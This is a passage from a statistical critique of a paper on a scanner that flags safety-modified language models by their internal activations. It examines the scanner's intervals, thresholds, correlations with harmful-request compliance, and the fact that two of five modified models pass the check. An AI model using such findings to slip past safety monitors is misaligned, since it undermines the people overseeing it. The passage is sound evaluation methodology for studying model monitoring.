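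The appendix lists four more models that are missing from the main table. Two modified Llama models score about 1.1, as expected. A Qwen base model scores 2.75, which is classified as a warning instead of critical, and a Gemma base model scores 5.29, higher than the 4.66 of its instruction-tuned version. With these four included, 13 of 18 models match their categories. The Gemma result is also some evidence against the claim that strong separation comes from safety training.

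Messenger argues that two of the four cross-validation errors are really correct results. Mistral complied with 95 percent of 20 harmful requests despite its instruction-tuned label, and the modified Llama model complied with 93 percent, so a critical result seems fair for both. This is reasonable for those models, but it changes the correct answer after the prediction is known. Labeling every model by its compliance would have been cleaner. Eight models complied with at least 75 percent of the requests, and the other six with at most 57 percent. A pass mark of 3.5 places 12 of the 14 models in the correct group, though that split also comes from looking at the data.

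Messenger also tests whether separation predicts compliance. The ordinary correlation is −0.546 with p = 0.043, and the rank correlation is −0.423 with p = 0.13. Using the lowest of the three concept scores gives p-values of 0.065 and 0.34. Messenger reports all four results and calls the relationship noisy. Holm's procedure would reject none of the four null hypotheses, because the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0125. An approximate 95 percent interval for the first correlation runs from −0.84 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

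### Three intervals that exclude their own estimates

In three of the 14 rows of the main table, the 95 percent interval does not contain the estimate beside it:

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 |

Messenger discusses only the first, which he attributes to upward bias. The tool picks the direction that best separates the available pairs, so the estimate comes out higher than the bootstrap median. Fitting does inflate d, but the estimates for the two base models are below their intervals.

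The other rows don't show a general upward bias either. The second-highest estimate, 5.67, is in the lower half of its interval (4.03 to 10.30). On a logarithmic scale, which suits intervals with long upper tails, eight of the 14 estimates lie above the middle of their interval and six below.

Resampling can't remove the bias from fitting, and the resampled values depend on whether the analyst refits the direction and layer for each resample.

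The paper's only statement on this is that the bootstrap resamples "cached activation projections", and the description on PyPI doesn't cover the bootstrap. A projection already depends on a direction and a layer, which suggests that both stayed fixed. If so, the resampled d values should centre slightly above the estimate, because resampled scores vary a little less than the original ones. For the first model, the centre would be about 8.6 or higher. All three estimates should then be well inside their intervals.

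Refitting in each resample would raise the values, as in the earlier noise example, and could explain the two base models. It could also help explain why a modified Llama model has an interval of 1.22 to 4.08 when its separation was at most 1.4 at every layer in a separate sweep. But refitting makes the first row harder to explain, because that interval should then be higher, not lower.

Neither procedure accounts for all three rows. For at least the first row, the estimate and the interval probably come from different calculations, perhaps at different layers or in different runs. The paper also assigns the same score of 5.67 to layer 16 in the appendix and to layer 13 in the discussion. The appendix lists layer 16 as the best layer for all seven models with 32 layers. The models are related, so this could be a coincidence, but layer 16 looks more like a preset choice than the result of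 seven separate searches.

The abstract of the April preprint, *AMS* (2026), already gives the scores of 8.4 and 0.69 but no intervals. This timing also suggests that the intervals may come from a later run.

Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval as the more honest summary. For the first model, this lowers the score from 8.37 to 3.64, so the model barely passes. For the two base models, it raises the scores, from 0.69 to 0.76 for one and from 0.48 to 0.52 for the other. A summary meant to be cautious should not be higher than the estimate. The classifications stay the same, but the advice doesn't work as a general correction.

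The lower end of the interval also doesn't correct for fitting on the same pairs. In the earlier noise example, the true separation was zero but the interval ran from 1.6 to 3.4, so an analyst following this advice would report a separation of 1.6.

The pass mark would also need to change, because it was designed for estimates. Using the lower ends of the intervals with a mark of 3.5, only two of the seven instruction-tuned models pass. A mark of 2.6 would classify 13 of the 14 models correctly by category, but that result comes from trying different marks on the same models. The nearest scores on either side of 2.6 are 2.53 and 2.79.

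### What held-out prompts and models would add

The paper acknowledges its main weaknesses: the direction-fitting step biases the scores, the thresholds came from the same models, and two modified models pass the first check. It also recommends testing a model's behaviour before relying on the tool. This is an improvement on Google's announcement in April, which gave ranges without intervals and a sample workflow for blocking models automatically.

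Messenger lists cross-validated direction selection as a future improvement and says he kept the existing method so that scores stayed comparable. He could have reported scores from both methods, since cross-fitting needs no new model runs if the activations are stored. With 16 pairs and 13 candidate layers, cross-fitting requires 208 directions for each model and concept.

Scores on held-out pairs would help show whether 0.69 and 0.48 are weak signals or noise, because a model with no separation would average zero on those pairs. They would also help show how much of the 8.37 remains.

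A further test would use prompts written by other people. In some of the pairs about overriding instructions, one prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions and the other politely asks for a summary, so the two differ in tone and task as well as intent. If the direction mostly tracks tone, cross-validation within the same 16 pairs would not reveal that.

The thresholds need to be tested on new models, as the paper acknowledges. Two of the five modified models in the main table pass the check, which would give a Wilson interval of 12 to 77 percent for the share of modified models that evade it. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten pass, the tool would have to catch all of 29 independently chosen modified models, with the thresholds fixed beforehand.

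### A write-up of the twenty scores

The invented data have no held-out prompts either, but a write-up can say so without becoming much longer:

> We drew ten harmful prompts at random from collection A and ten benign prompts from collection B, with no matched pairs or shared templates, and gave each prompt one score. We had fitted the direction and chosen the layer on other prompts. Harmful prompts scored 1.00 higher on average (means 2.40 and 1.40, standard deviations 0.92 and 0.83; 95% t interval for the difference 0.18 to 1.82; two-sided p = 0.02). Cohen's d, using the pooled standard deviation of 0.88, was 1.14 (95% noncentral t interval 0.18 to 2.08), and Hedges' g was 1.09. The AUC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.93, calculated on the log-odds scale). We tried all 21 possible thresholds and kept the one with the highest Youden's J, choosing the fewest false positives in a tie. The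 chosen threshold, 2.25, flagged six harmful prompts and one benign prompt, for an apparent J of 0.50. Thresholds of 1.75 and 1.95 had the same J. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave a J of 0.30. A sweep over a metric with no signal would reach 0.50 in about 8 percent of batches. The difference in means was our only planned comparison. The data suggest that harmful prompts from collection A score higher than benign prompts from collection B, but they are not enough to recommend a threshold.

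The write-up gives counts for the chosen threshold but no intervals for the two rates. An ordinary Wilson interval would not account for the threshold sweep, so it would make the apparent performance look better supported than it is.

This summary would be misleading even though its numbers are correct: "Harmful prompts scored much higher (d = 1.14, p = 0.01), and the metric detected 80 percent of them." It leaves out the sample size and the fact that the p-value is one-sided. It also omits that the detection rate is for the tied threshold of 1.75, which flags 30 percent of benign prompts as well. If an abstract has room for only one result, the best one to report is the gap, with its interval and the number of prompts.

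A plan written before the main run makes it easier to report every choice. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, set the sample size, the smallest difference worth reporting and the rules for rejecting a result before running 30,000 prompts per condition. The study measured how heavy the upper tail of a model's toxicity scores is. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small Qwen model's input appeared to raise the tail measure by 0.28, almost three times the smallest difference worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

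The pilot passed a standard goodness-of-fit test despite the problem, but it failed the sample-size rule. Only the top 5 percent of scores counted towards the tail, which left 100 per condition when the plan required at least 500.

Zhou also set a rule that two models can be called practically the same only if the whole 95 percent interval for their difference lies inside a band chosen as negligible. A non-significant test is not enough, because tests on small batches often miss real differences. With ten prompts per category and the spread of the invented data, the interval extends 0.82 on either side of the observed gap. An analyst who considers gaps below 0.5 negligible therefore could not show equivalence with that batch, even if the observed gap were zero.

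### A checklist, and the software behind the numbers

The items below apply to most comparisons between prompt categories. The last column shows how the scanner study handles them.

| Item | What to report | Messenger's study |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and unit | Source of the prompts, number per category, and what counts as one observation | 16 purpose-written pairs per concept, resampled as pairs |
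| Raw gap | Both means and both standard deviations | Missing from the results table |
| Effect size | d or g, and which standard deviation is the denominator | d with the pooled standard deviation, written as σ |
| Interval | Level, method, and any steps repeated in each resample | 95% percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples; refitting unclear |
| Choices made on the data | Direction, layer, token position, scaling and excluded prompts | Direction and layer, both disclosed |
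| Threshold | Criterion, candidates tried and tie-break | Midpoints between groups of models |
| Held-out result | Performance on prompts used for no choice, or cross-validation if there are none | Leave-one-out across models; no held-out prompts |
| Comparisons | Every category, metric and test tried, including those without a notable result | 42 scores and four correlations |

Software can calculate most of these numbers, but the analyst still has to give it the right rows. The Python library Ictonyx calculates percentile and BCa intervals for effect sizes. Its developers designed it for 5 to 30 repeated runs of a machine learning model and recommend BCa for most uses, but with ten prompts per category, BCa has the weaknesses described earlier. Arawjo maintains another Python package, evalstats, and checks its recommended interval methods on simulated evaluation data.

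A basic bootstrap function treats every row as a separate observation, so it ignores pairs and clusters unless the analyst specifies them. A package that receives only finished scores can't refit a direction.

The report should name the package, its version, the function and the random seed, since defaults differ. Publishing the individual scores and the analysis script is even better. With the script and the stored activations, readers could see which layer produced the scanner's 8.37 and what changed in each resample.
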